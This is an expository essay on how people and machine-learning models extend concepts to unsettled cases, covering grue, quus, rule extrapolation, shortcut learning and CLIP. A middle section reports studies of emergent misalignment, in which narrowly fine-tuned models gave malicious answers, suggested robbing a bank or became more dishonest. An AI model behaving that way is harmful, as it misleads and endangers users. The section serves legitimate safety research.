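Philosophers had found the same difficulty in ordinary reasoning. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue", which applies to green objects examined before some future time $t$ and to blue objects not examined before $t$. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit past observations equally well, but they imply different colours for emeralds not examined before $t$.

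Goodman argued that "grue" is no more artificial than "green" just because its definition mentions a date. He defined "bleen" as blue before $t$ and green afterwards. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before $t$ and otherwise bleen", which also mentions a date. Goodman's solution was that people should rely on entrenched predicates, meaning those they have often used in successful predictions. His preference for "green" therefore depends on how people have used the word in the past as well as on the emeralds.

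Saul Kripke raised a more radical doubt in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Imagine a woman who has never added numbers as large as 57. When someone asks her for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x,y<57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If so, she should have answered 5. All her earlier sums fit both functions, and the sceptic asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus.

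Ordinary doubt about induction concerns whether past observations support a prediction. Anyone who waits until $t$ can look at the emeralds and see whether they are green or blue. Kripke's sceptic grants that the woman knows everything about her own past, including all that ever went through her mind, and asks what made 125 the right answer given what she meant. Waiting does not help, because her saying "125" tomorrow would show only what she says then. The sum 68 + 57 is a settled case as defined here, since every competent speaker agrees on the answer. Kripke's puzzle is about what that agreement rests on, but in the case of the ventilated patient there was no agreement in the first place.

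Kripke rejected the most natural reply, that she meant plus because she was disposed to give sums. He objected that people are also disposed to make mistakes, and that nobody has a disposition to add numbers too long to read. He also objected that a disposition determines what she would answer, when the question was what she should answer. Trained classifiers illustrate this last objection. A classifier's parameters fix an output for every possible input, and anyone can discover these outputs by running it, but nobody would infer that they are all correct. Kripke also pointed out that whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on what its designer meant it to do. The designers of a death classifier meant it to label dead people "dead", but that intention doesn't settle whether an output is a malfunction when they disagree about who is dead.

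Others reply that plus is a simpler function than quus. Kripke thought that simplicity could help someone choose between two hypotheses only if there was a fact for them to be about. This may not matter to an engineer who only wants to predict what a network will do, but she still has to measure simplicity in some language, and Goodman's speakers of "grue" would measure it differently. Simplicity also doesn't help her choose between "the heart has stopped" and "the brain has stopped" as criteria for death, since they are about equally simple.

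David Lewis argued that some properties are more natural than others, and that the more natural ones are better candidates for what a word means. On his view, addition is a better candidate than quus, and green than grue, because of how the world is, whatever a speaker has in mind. Preferring natural properties would rule out most of the absurd classifiers among the 64. But the permanent loss of circulation and the permanent loss of brain function both seem to be fairly natural biological properties, so the choice the Harvard committee faced would remain.

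Kripke's own answer, drawn from Wittgenstein, appeals to the community. He conceded that no fact about the woman in isolation makes it true that she means plus. Other people treat her as meaning plus as long as her answers agree with theirs, and they correct her when she says 5. This explains how someone can be wrong about 68 + 57, but it explains much less about cases where competent people disagree, because they have no shared answer to correct anyone with.

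None of these replies identifies a fact about people that decides every future case in advance, so in principle people are no better placed than machines. In practice they have some advantages. They share a biology and similar schooling, and nearly all children who learn to add small numbers go on to answer 125 for 68 + 57 without anyone telling them to rule out quus. This shared bias explains why people agree, but it does not explain why they are right. People also usually know something about why a classification matters, and a classifier's training loss does not include this knowledge. They continue to correct one another, whereas most classifiers' parameters stop changing after training. Language models may have picked up some of this from text, and in 2026 researchers turned Kripke's puzzle into tests for them.

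### A prompt outside the grammar

The point has an exact version for language models, which assign a probability to each possible next token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) given the tokens so far. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of a string $x$ in the training distribution and $q$ the model's probabilities. Training lowers

$$L(q)=-\sum_x p(x)\sum_i \log q(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, consider a model that learns the language $a^n b^n$, which consists of ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. Every string in it obeys two rules. It contains as many a's as b's, and no a comes after a b. Suppose the model then receives the prompt bbaab, an example from Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*. The prompt already breaks the order rule, and nothing the model adds can repair that. But it contains two a's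 and three b's, so the model can still satisfy the counting rule by adding one a and stopping, which gives bbaaba. If it stops at once, or adds another b and stops, it breaks both rules.

No string in the language begins with bbaab, so $p(x)=0$ for every string that does. In the formula, each term that contains the model's probabilities after bbaab is therefore multiplied by zero. Changing those probabilities leaves $L$ the same, so the completion is what statisticians call non-identifiable. Two models could both have the lowest possible loss on unlimited data even if one always restored the balance after such a prompt and the other never did.

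Reizinger and colleagues tested this with a Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. They trained it on grammatical strings and gave it ungrammatical prompts of eight symbols. Across 20 training runs, it kept the counts equal in an average of 43.7% of cases. They also trained two models with an extra loss term, which encouraged equal counts on such prompts in one model and discouraged them in the other. All three models reached the same minimal test loss but kept the counts equal at very different rates.

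Few prompts to a real language model have a probability of exactly zero. But if a type of prompt makes up a billionth of the training distribution, the model's completions of it have a weight of only a billionth in the average loss. Reizinger and colleagues prove a related result about in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. For one family of training distributions that produce this ability, they construct other distributions that are arbitrarily close by a standard measure but lack the ability.

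The loss does not determine how a model completes such prompts, so the architecture can affect the completion. Mészáros and colleagues trained several architectures on six small languages and gave each model prompts that broke one of two rules. The table shows how often the completed string followed the other rule in four of the languages. The LSTM is an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward, and the xLSTM is a recent extension of it. Mamba belongs to a newer family that does not use the Transformer's attention mechanism.

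| | Even number of a's | Equal a's and b's | Paired, nested square brackets | Equal a's, b's and c's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 45% | 66% | 98% | 19% |
| xLSTM | 68% | 44% | 69% | 12% |
| LSTM | 86% | 38% | 54% | 7% |
| Mamba | 59% | 30% | 64% | 10% |
| Chance | 50% | 15% | 13% | 0.3% |

These figures are averages over five runs, and they are somewhat inflated because the researchers selected the highest rule accuracies. In the language $a^n b^n$, all four architectures followed both rules perfectly on grammatical prompts and differed only on ungrammatical ones. The Transformer's poor result on even numbers is harder to interpret, because it also scored below chance on ordinary prompts in that language.

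Equal counts may not be the right thing to preserve. The strings of $a^n b^n$ are also exactly those whose first half is all a's and whose second half is all b's. Someone who had learned the language in that form might complete bbaab with bbb, which gives bbaabbbb. The second half is then all b's, as that rule requires, but the answer would fail the experiment's test. Mészáros and colleagues acknowledge that the rules have equivalent formulations. The prompt is thus an unsettled case, and the scores measure agreement with one way of extending the language. In a small pilot study, people also preserved the equal counts more often than chance, though less often than the Transformer did.

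Mészáros and colleagues also ask what a rational learner would do with such a prompt. Their ideal learner considers every computable model $p_i$, gives it a starting weight of $2^{-K(p_i)}$, where $K(p_i)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes it, and then increases the weights of the models that fit the data. It predicts by taking the weighted average of the models' predictions. Nobody could run this procedure, because $K$ is not computable, but it makes the role of bias explicit. In ordinary sequence prediction, enough data will overcome almost any choice of starting weights. For a prompt with zero probability, the answer depends on the starting weights even with infinite data. These weights also depend on the programming language used to measure program length, which raises Goodman's problem again.

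The training data therefore cannot determine these completions without an inductive bias. Part of the Transformer's bias seems to be towards simple rules, since it learned the order of the letters before it learned to match their counts.

### What pretraining adds

Developers pretrain most current systems on a large, broad body of data and then fine-tune them, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples for some purpose. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained parameters rather than arbitrary ones, so everything the model learned in pretraining is part of its inductive bias in fine-tuning.

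How well fine-tuning generalises depends heavily on what the model already represents. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a relation tends to generalise better when the model's encoding of that relation was already close to linear. Across 17 relations, the correlation averages about 0.87 over ten models. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) tests knowledge isolated from anything in pretraining, and finds that fine-tuning on it often generalises surprisingly narrowly. Models can generalise more flexibly when the same information is given as examples in the prompt.

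Chance can also affect how a pretrained model generalises. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) examines text classifiers trained from the same pretrained model, BERT, that differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the examples and the initial values of the final layer. They did about equally well on ordinary test data, but on diagnostic examples from outside it, some relied on crude heuristics and others generalised properly. *Sometimes I am a Tree* reports similar differences between seeds in language models that learn to form questions. In that study, the mix of training sentences influenced whether a model extended a rule about word order or one about sentence structure. Both studies concern settled cases, since speakers of English know which sentences are correct.

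### Broad effects of narrow fine-tuning

A bias from pretraining can make a model generalise from its training examples much more widely than its trainers expect. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security vulnerability. They reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of free-form questions, where the original model never did. The effect did not appear when the training requests explained that the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class.

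In *Weird Generalization* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model to give birds their outdated nineteenth-century names. The model then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century even in conversations unrelated to birds, and named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Both studies test settled cases, because competent people agree that the telegraph is not new and that an assistant should not give malicious advice. They show how far a model will generalise, but not whether it can handle a case for which people have no answer.

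Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the insecure-code effect at OpenAI and also found it after training models on wrong advice in eight other fields, including law, health and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for each answer instead of a text to imitate. Wang and colleagues take this to suggest that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

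They looked for that representation by breaking the model's internal activity into millions of separate features. One of these, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, was active in all the misaligned models they examined. A persona here is a consistent pattern of behaviour that fits a short description of a character. When they strengthened the feature in the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers, and when they suppressed it in the fine-tuned models, the misalignment decreased. These results are good evidence that fine-tuning made use of something already in the model. The change was also easy to undo, since training on 200 benign examples after the insecure code removed the misalignment completely.

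The size of the effect varies greatly. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six smaller models trained on a mix of narrow data and ordinary chat. Only one became significantly misaligned, at 18%.

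Harmless-looking data can also have broad effects. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions. All the answers were factually defensible, but one version leaned right and another left. Each model's views shifted in the same direction as its training answers on criminal justice, the environment and even food and holidays, but hardly at all on control topics such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing. Putting five of the training examples in the original model's prompt shifted its answers the same way, but less. When asked open questions, such as what it thought of a particular group of people, the right-leaning model gave extreme answers 28% of the time, and the original model never did. Unlike the chat data in *Activation Oracles*, generic data in the training mix did not remove the effect.

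Ideology may be only part of the explanation, because the fine-tuning may also have made the right-leaning model more willing to go along with whatever a user seemed to want. The model's score for extreme content rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on prompts that probed for hard-right views, and from 0.11 to 0.31 on prompts that probed for hard-left views. Many of these prompts pushed towards extreme content.

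If the examples fixed how far a behaviour should spread, it would not matter which part of the network a trainer adjusted. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, show that it does. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice in one field and measured the rate of unsafe answers in that field, $p_{\text{in}}$, and in others, $p_{\text{out}}$. When they updated all the layers, the results for each pair of fields fell close to a line

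$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})\approx \alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. Roughly the same line held for different models, and changes to the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along it. But when they trained on medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself advice, the slope $\beta$ was 0.63 if they updated only the first three layers and 0.37 if they updated only the last three. The line is a less reliable guide to a new model. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted each model's unsafe answers from the others, the median $R^2$ was 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect prediction.

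*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that the context of training has a similar influence. It describes experiments in which models are fine-tuned to behave in some way while playing a character. The new behaviour spreads more widely to other contexts if earlier training has brought that character closer to the model's default behaviour.

Narrow solutions seem hard to reach with ordinary training methods. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning-rate schedule to look for a model that had learned the risky financial advice equally well without becoming broadly misaligned, and found none. In most of their runs, misalignment increased as the training loss fell. They cite an earlier finding by Soligo and colleagues that training reaches the general solution more easily than the narrow one.

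These effects also arise from datasets that researchers did not design to produce them. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes an automated search that found unintended generalisations in Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1. Many of the failures in Tülu 3, whose training data is public, had identifiable causes in that data. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case at Anthropic in which a dataset meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills made it more dishonest.

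### Rational extension or overreach?

The result with the birds is arguably rational. Suppose a model treats its training examples as evidence about who wrote them, and each old name is twice as probable from a nineteenth-century writer as from a modern one. Twenty independent examples then multiply the odds in favour of the older writer by $2^{20}$, or about a million. The model need not calculate this explicitly, because training makes the examples more probable, and writing like someone from the nineteenth century is one way to make them more probable.

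But a modern assistant who follows a convention of using old bird names would produce the same examples. The examples are equally likely under both hypotheses, so the choice depends on how probable each was beforehand. Pretraining text presumably contains far more nineteenth-century writers than modern assistants with this habit, so the broad hypothesis starts out more probable. It may be a sensible guess about where some text came from, but it is a poor guess about what a trainer wants. A museum employee whose manager told her to label specimens with their old names would not infer that she should also describe the telegraph as a new invention.

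The experiment with the computer security class is the best evidence that a model's generalisation can depend on the reason for its examples. Insecure code suggests malice when the user has not asked for it, but not when the user wants to study it, and the models generalised accordingly. Hart's judge similarly decides how far a rule reaches by asking what it is for. But the experiment does not show that the models considered the purpose of the examples, because mentioning a class could simply have made a benign writer more probable.

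Most of these generalisations do badly by the standards for a justified application. The model with the bird names contradicted its earlier statements about the date, so it was not consistent with precedent. People also find it hard to work out what such training implies for further cases. Ye and colleagues built 6,575 datasets with surprising side effects and asked machine-learning researchers to predict a behaviour that each of 64 datasets would induce. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A frontier language model was right 86% of the time, so the side effects follow some regularity, but people mostly cannot recover it by reading the examples. The effects of ordinary training data may be easier to predict, because the pipeline that built these datasets searched for ones that would surprise an auditor.

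The economics experiment is a harder case because informed people disagree about some of its test questions. A right-leaning answer about criminal justice is not a mistake in the way that a wrong date is. But the model was fine-tuned only on arguments about economics, and those give no reason to change a view about criminal justice. Someone who opposes rent control still needs separate reasons to support longer prison sentences. Writers with right-leaning opinions on economics often have them on criminal justice too, and a model can learn this pattern from their texts.

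## What do trained classifiers do with cases unlike their training data?

Language models learn so much in pretraining that it is hard to trace why they generalise as they do. A classifier with three inputs and two training examples is small enough to work out by hand, and it still classifies the ventilated patient.

### A classifier that counts signs

Write 1 for a sign of life that is present and 0 for one that is absent, in the order heartbeat, breathing, working brain. The two training examples are (0,0,0), labelled "dead", and (1,1,1), labelled "alive". A linear classifier computes the score

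$$s(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+w_3x_3+b$$

and outputs "alive" if the score is positive and "dead" if it is negative. Many choices of the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ separate the two examples. The one described earlier, the maximum-margin classifier, has its boundary as far as possible from the nearest example. If we fix the scale so that the living example scores at least +1 and the dead one at most −1, that distance is at least $1/\lVert w\rVert$, and we maximise it by making the weights as small as possible. The dead example requires $b\le -1$, so the weights must add up to at least 2 for the living example to reach +1. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal, which gives weights of 2/3 each and an offset of −1.

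The ventilated patient is (1,0,0) and scores 2/3 − 1 = −1/3, so the classifier labels him dead, as before. But suppose the box on the hospital's form is labelled only "breathing", and a nurse ticks it because the ventilator is moving air through his lungs. He is now (1,1,0) and scores 4/3 − 1 = +1/3, so the classifier labels him alive. Before ventilators, both ways of filling in the form would have produced the same records, so no training example supports one over the other. The classifier compares the number of ticks with 1.5, and no step of that calculation concerns which sign matters.

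The criteria that people argued about are also linear classifiers. "Alive if the heart beats" has weights (2,0,0), and "alive if the brain works" has weights (0,0,2), both with an offset of −1. Each classifies the two examples correctly, but its boundary is only 0.5 from them, compared with about 0.87 for the count. The maximum-margin method therefore selects the count, which has no obvious medical rationale.

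Ordinary training leads to the same rule. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues show in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that if a linear boundary can separate the examples, gradient descent on a standard loss turns the weights towards the maximum-margin direction. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the loss on such data never reaches a minimum, so the weights keep growing as their direction settles.

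This growth affects the classifier's confidence, because the classifier converts the score $s$ into a probability of "alive", $1/(1+e^{-s})$. When it gives each training label a probability of 99.9%, it gives the ventilated patient's label 91%. Training until the training labels reach 99.9999% raises the patient's label to 99%, without any new information about ventilators. Stopping early can change the label itself. If the weights and the offset all start at zero, the first few small steps raise the weights and hardly move the offset, so a classifier stopped there fits both examples and labels (1,0,0) alive. Further training lowers the offset and reverses that label.

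### When no label on the list is right

Deep networks usually make the same kind of forced choice. They convert the score $f_k(x)$ for each label $k$ into a probability with the softmax function,

$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(x)}}.$$

The probabilities always add up to one, so nothing is left over for "none of these".

Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Bayes-TrEx*, searched for images to which a classifier would give a chosen label with high confidence. One classifier had learned to recognise cubes, cylinders and spheres in computer-generated scenes. They removed the cubes from the scenes, added cones, and found images that the classifier labelled with high confidence as containing a cube. An analysis of which pixels influenced the output confirmed that it was mistaking cones for cubes. Another classifier had learned only five kinds of clothing. It understandably labelled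 sneakers as sandals or ankle boots, but it also labelled some bags as ankle boots with about 99% confidence. The ordinary test set contained no bag that the classifier mistook for a boot. Booth and colleagues looked for such images deliberately and generated them with another network, so their results do not show how common the errors are.

Existing use settles these cases, because a bag is clearly not a boot. The classifier could not answer correctly because the correct label was not among its options.

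### Far from the data

Most image networks in these studies are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, consider what happens when someone multiplies an input $x$ by a larger and larger number $\alpha$. The input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, each score changes at a constant rate, and the label with the highest rate pulls away from the others. Under a mild condition, they prove that for almost every $x$ there is a label $k$ with

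$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}p_k(\alpha x)=1.$$

A network can therefore assign a class with nearly 100% confidence to an input that resembles nothing in its training data. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, multiplying random noise by about 8 was typically enough to produce 99.9% confidence.

Real images have a maximum brightness, so the theorem does not directly apply to them. But when Hein and colleagues limited the scaled noise to the permitted range, the same network still gave 99.9% of the images a confidence above 95%. They also show that an older design, the radial basis function network, gives every label nearly the same probability far from its training data, so high confidence there is a product of the architecture.

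Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found similar behaviour in simple ReLU networks trained to predict a number. Beyond the training range, the networks' predictions almost immediately become linear along any direction from the origin, so a network that has learned a curve will usually continue it as a straight line. Xu and colleagues proved this for very wide two-layer networks and observed it in networks of other sizes.

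More encouragingly, they also prove that such a network learns to extrapolate correctly if the true function is linear and the training data cover every direction from the origin. This condition can fail when some combinations of features are missing, for example when camels appear only in deserts. Hospital records in which the three signs of life always occur together fall far short of it, because they all lie on one line.

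In other experiments, networks became less confident on strange inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested image and text models on eight datasets and found that predictions tended to drift towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. The constant was often close to the best prediction possible without using the input. For a standard classifier, that prediction gives each label a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to trained layers responding strongly to only a few patterns. An unfamiliar input contains less of those patterns, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's fixed offsets dominate the output.

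The two findings concern different changes to the input. Hein's theorem is about inputs whose signal grows without limit. Kang and colleagues mostly used images of ordinary brightness in which noise, blur or an unusual style had disrupted familiar patterns. Hein's own measurements partly agree with theirs. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence fell from 95% on its own test images to 80% on photographs of house numbers, which belonged to none of its ten classes. An uninformed guess would have had a confidence of 10%. Drift towards the constant is a tendency with known exceptions, such as images designed to fool the network.

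The constant prediction that classifiers drift toward on unfamiliar inputs is not necessarily cautious. If 95% of a hospital's records are labeled "alive", a classifier that has drifted all the way to this constant will label every unfamiliar record "alive" with 95% confidence. The standard classifiers that Kang and colleagues tested never abstained, however unfamiliar the input.

We can learn little from either result about the ventilated patient. In the three-sign example, (1,1,0) is closer to both the living example (distance 1) and the dead one (1.41) than those two are to each other (1.73). Each of the patient's values is also ordinary, and only the combination is new.

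### A cat with an elephant's skin

The closest test with images uses pictures that have the outline of one thing and the surface of another. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 such pictures, including a cat with the skin of an elephant, using software that repaints one image in the visual style of another. They showed the pictures to people and to convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard design for image recognition. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs.

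People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and then had 1.5 seconds to choose one of 16 categories. They were told that there was no right or wrong answer. When people's responses matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The same figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used network, and ranged from 17.2% to 42.9% for three other networks. ResNet-50 gave the cat a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant.

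The networks did not need to learn shape, because texture was nearly sufficient on ImageNet. A network that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain the outline of most objects, still had the right label among its top five guesses 70% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every training image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. After training on these images, the same type of network chose shape over texture 81% of the time. Which images the network classified as cats therefore depended on which features had varied in its training data.

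Whether the elephant-skinned cat is a settled case depends on the question. People nearly all agree about what the picture shows, but the experimenters did not ask them whether a living animal with a cat's body and an elephant's skin would be a cat. A biologist would probably want to know about its parents. The experimenters also did not ask for reasons, so the agreement shows that people share a perceptual bias, much as children share a bias towards plus over quus, but not that they have a justification for it.

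Later work has made the figures for networks less certain. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a share of shape responses doesn't reflect how often a model recognises either the shape or the texture. A network that identifies 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. When they let CNNs choose from all the ImageNet labels instead of a short list, the networks identified the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%. People also had difficulty, especially with the textures. Participants' agreement was 0.73 about the shapes and 0.29 about the textures, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A picture of this kind may combine a clear cue with an obscure one, and the choice between them is then weak evidence of a preference for shape or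 texture.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one kind of cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. They conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape (small details of form rather than the whole outline). Models trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on satellite and aerial images depended more on texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing texture from the background, while leaving the object unchanged, raised an ordinary network's shape score about as much as retraining on repainted images did. Some of the gain from 22% to 81% may therefore come from ignoring backgrounds. These criticisms weaken the claim that CNNs use only texture, but not the finding that changing the training images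 can change which feature determines the classification when features conflict.

### Conflicting cues in current models

Models that process both images and text are now used for many tasks that image classifiers used to perform. By default, they tend to classify by shape rather than texture, according to *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), but the wording of the prompt can shift them towards texture with little effect on their accuracy. A prompt that mentions texture arguably changes the question, so this shift is not quite the failure of stability described earlier, where only the phrasing changed. But if a neutral prompt leaves open whether to classify by shape or texture, the model's tendency to use shape is a default it acquired in training.

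Misleading cues also still influence frontier models. *CueClash* (2026) tests how well models judge the arrangement of objects in three-dimensional space when the objects' positions in the flat image suggest either the right answer or the wrong one. Given the image and verbal definitions of the spatial relations, Claude Opus 5.5 was right 95.3% of the time when this cue was correct and 80.7% when it was wrong. Given the objects' ground coordinates instead of an image, it scored 98.7% and 92.3%, so much of the difficulty seems to be in working out the spatial layout from the image. In a version of the test with a second view of the scene, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 87.7% to 57.4% when the cue was wrong, while Claude Opus 5.5 showed no clear difference.

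There is a standard theory of how to combine conflicting cues rationally when both are evidence about one quantity. If $\sigma_I^2$ is the variance of the errors that someone makes from the image alone, and $\sigma_T^2$ the variance from a text description alone, then under simple assumptions the image should receive the weight

$$w_I=\frac{1/\sigma_I^2}{1/\sigma_I^2+1/\sigma_T^2}.$$

The less reliable cue therefore counts for less. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) compares this ideal with the weights that six open models actually used as the reliability of the cues varied. Two of them, including Qwen3-VL-32B, adjusted their weights almost exactly as the formula requires (a slope of 0.99, where 1 is ideal). Phi-4-multimodal adjusted much less, with a slope of 0.23. In a second experiment, images showed things in colours different from those that language would predict,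 and models reported the colour in the image 64% to 79% of the time.

Some models can resolve a conflict between cues in a justifiable way. But the formula for doing so requires the error rate of each cue, which nobody can measure without a true value to compare with. For example, to find out how reliable a heartbeat is as a sign of life when the brain has stopped, a doctor would first have to know whether such patients are alive.

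### When is a feature a shortcut?

Texture on ImageNet is an example of a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in training but is not what the concept is about. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) popularised the term in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, which collects cases from many fields. In one, a network recognised cows on grass but often missed them in unusual places such as a beach. Zech and colleagues (2018) found that networks trained to detect pneumonia could also identify the hospital system an X-ray came from, partly by a metal token technicians place at the edge of the picture. Pneumonia was much more common in one hospital's X-rays than in another's, so the hospital helped predict the diagnosis.

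Shortcuts can explain some puzzling extrapolation. One of Kang's networks estimated age from photographs of faces. When Kang and colleagues added speckled noise to the photographs, the network's predictions moved away from the constant guess towards higher ages. They suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

In all these examples, people know what the concept is about, so they can say which feature is the shortcut. Nobody thinks a metal token is part of what pneumonia is. In the case of death after 1950, people disagreed about which feature was the shortcut. The Harvard committee in effect treated the heartbeat as one, and its opponents could say the same of the working brain.

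One way to remove shortcuts is to compare data from different sources. Much of Arjovsky's thesis is about methods for finding relationships that hold in every source, on the assumption that spurious ones will vary. This would help with the metal token, because hospitals differ in how they mark X-rays. It would not have helped separate heartbeat from brain function as criteria for death in 1940, because the two went together in every hospital.

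### What broad pretraining changed

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with captions from the internet, rather than on images labelled from a fixed list. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and training adjusts them to give an image and its caption similar representations. To classify a photograph, a user supplies descriptions such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the one whose representation is closest to the photograph's. A user can therefore add a new label by writing it down, though CLIP can still only pick from the list supplied.

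Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) reported in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* that CLIP had the same accuracy on ImageNet as ResNet-101, a network trained on ImageNet's labels. The two models performed very differently on other images of the same kinds of object.

| Test images | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 76.2% | 76.2% |
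| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| Paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| Objects in unusual positions and settings | 32.6% | 72.3% |

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) found that the diversity of CLIP's training images accounted for most of its robustness. They separated this effect from those of training set size, the use of language in training and in testing, and the loss function, which contributed little or nothing. The captions therefore explained little of the robustness, even though language seems to carry information about concepts that bare labels lack. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that guidance from language shifts image classifiers markedly from texture towards shape. The two findings are compatible, because a classifier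 can rely more on shape without becoming much more accurate on a new kind of image.

If the diversity of its training data explains CLIP's robustness, CLIP may have done well on sketches because it had already seen sketches. Radford and colleagues checked for near-copies of test images in the training data and found that these copies rarely changed a score by more than 0.1 percentage points. But a training image can make a test easier without being a near-copy of a test image. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) took a large public set of captioned images and removed those that resembled the test images more closely than ImageNet's training photographs do. A CLIP model trained on the rest did worse on some tests but remained much more robust than networks trained on ImageNet, so close resemblance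 does not fully explain CLIP's robustness.

A year later, the same group's *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) was more sceptical, concluding that web-scale training creates an illusion of out-of-distribution generalisation. The group built a training set of natural photographs, with no drawings or other renditions, and CLIP models trained on it did much worse on renditions. The earlier filter had removed the drawings most like the test images but left many others in. Together, the experiments suggest that CLIP needs to have seen drawings, but not ones that closely resemble the test images.

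Whether a sketch of a cat was new to CLIP matters to anyone who takes its scores as evidence about its ability to extend concepts, though it may not matter to people who use these systems. Pretraining on the web can also bring a kind of case into the training distribution without settling how to classify it. For example, a large enough set of training text probably includes many discussions of brain death by people who disagree about it.

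### Do networks abstract?

The philosopher Cameron Buckner takes a more favourable view of what networks learn. In *Empiricism without Magic* (2018) he argues that deep convolutional networks perform a kind of abstraction that empiricist philosophers described but could not explain. John Locke held that people form general ideas from experience of particular things. His general idea of a triangle had to cover every kind of triangle, so it could not be specifically equilateral or scalene, yet it somehow had to be every kind at once. George Berkeley and David Hume thought that no one could form such an idea. They held that a person thinks of one particular triangle and lets it stand for the others. But this requires an explanation of how the person knows which others it stands for.

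Buckner calls his answer transformational abstraction. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters all over an image, each responding to a pattern such as an edge at a certain angle. A pooling step then keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood, so the result stays nearly the same if the edge moves slightly. Later layers repeat this on combinations of patterns. After many layers, pictures of triangles with very different pixels can have similar representations, because the network has discarded much of the variation in position, size and angle, which Buckner calls nuisance variation. The network can then treat many kinds of triangle alike without storing a picture of a triangle in general, which is roughly what Locke wanted the general idea for.

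One objection is that the networks did not learn this from experience alone, because engineers built the filters and pooling into them. Buckner replies in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023) that empiricists accepted inborn general faculties such as memory, imagination and attention, and denied only inborn knowledge of particular subjects.

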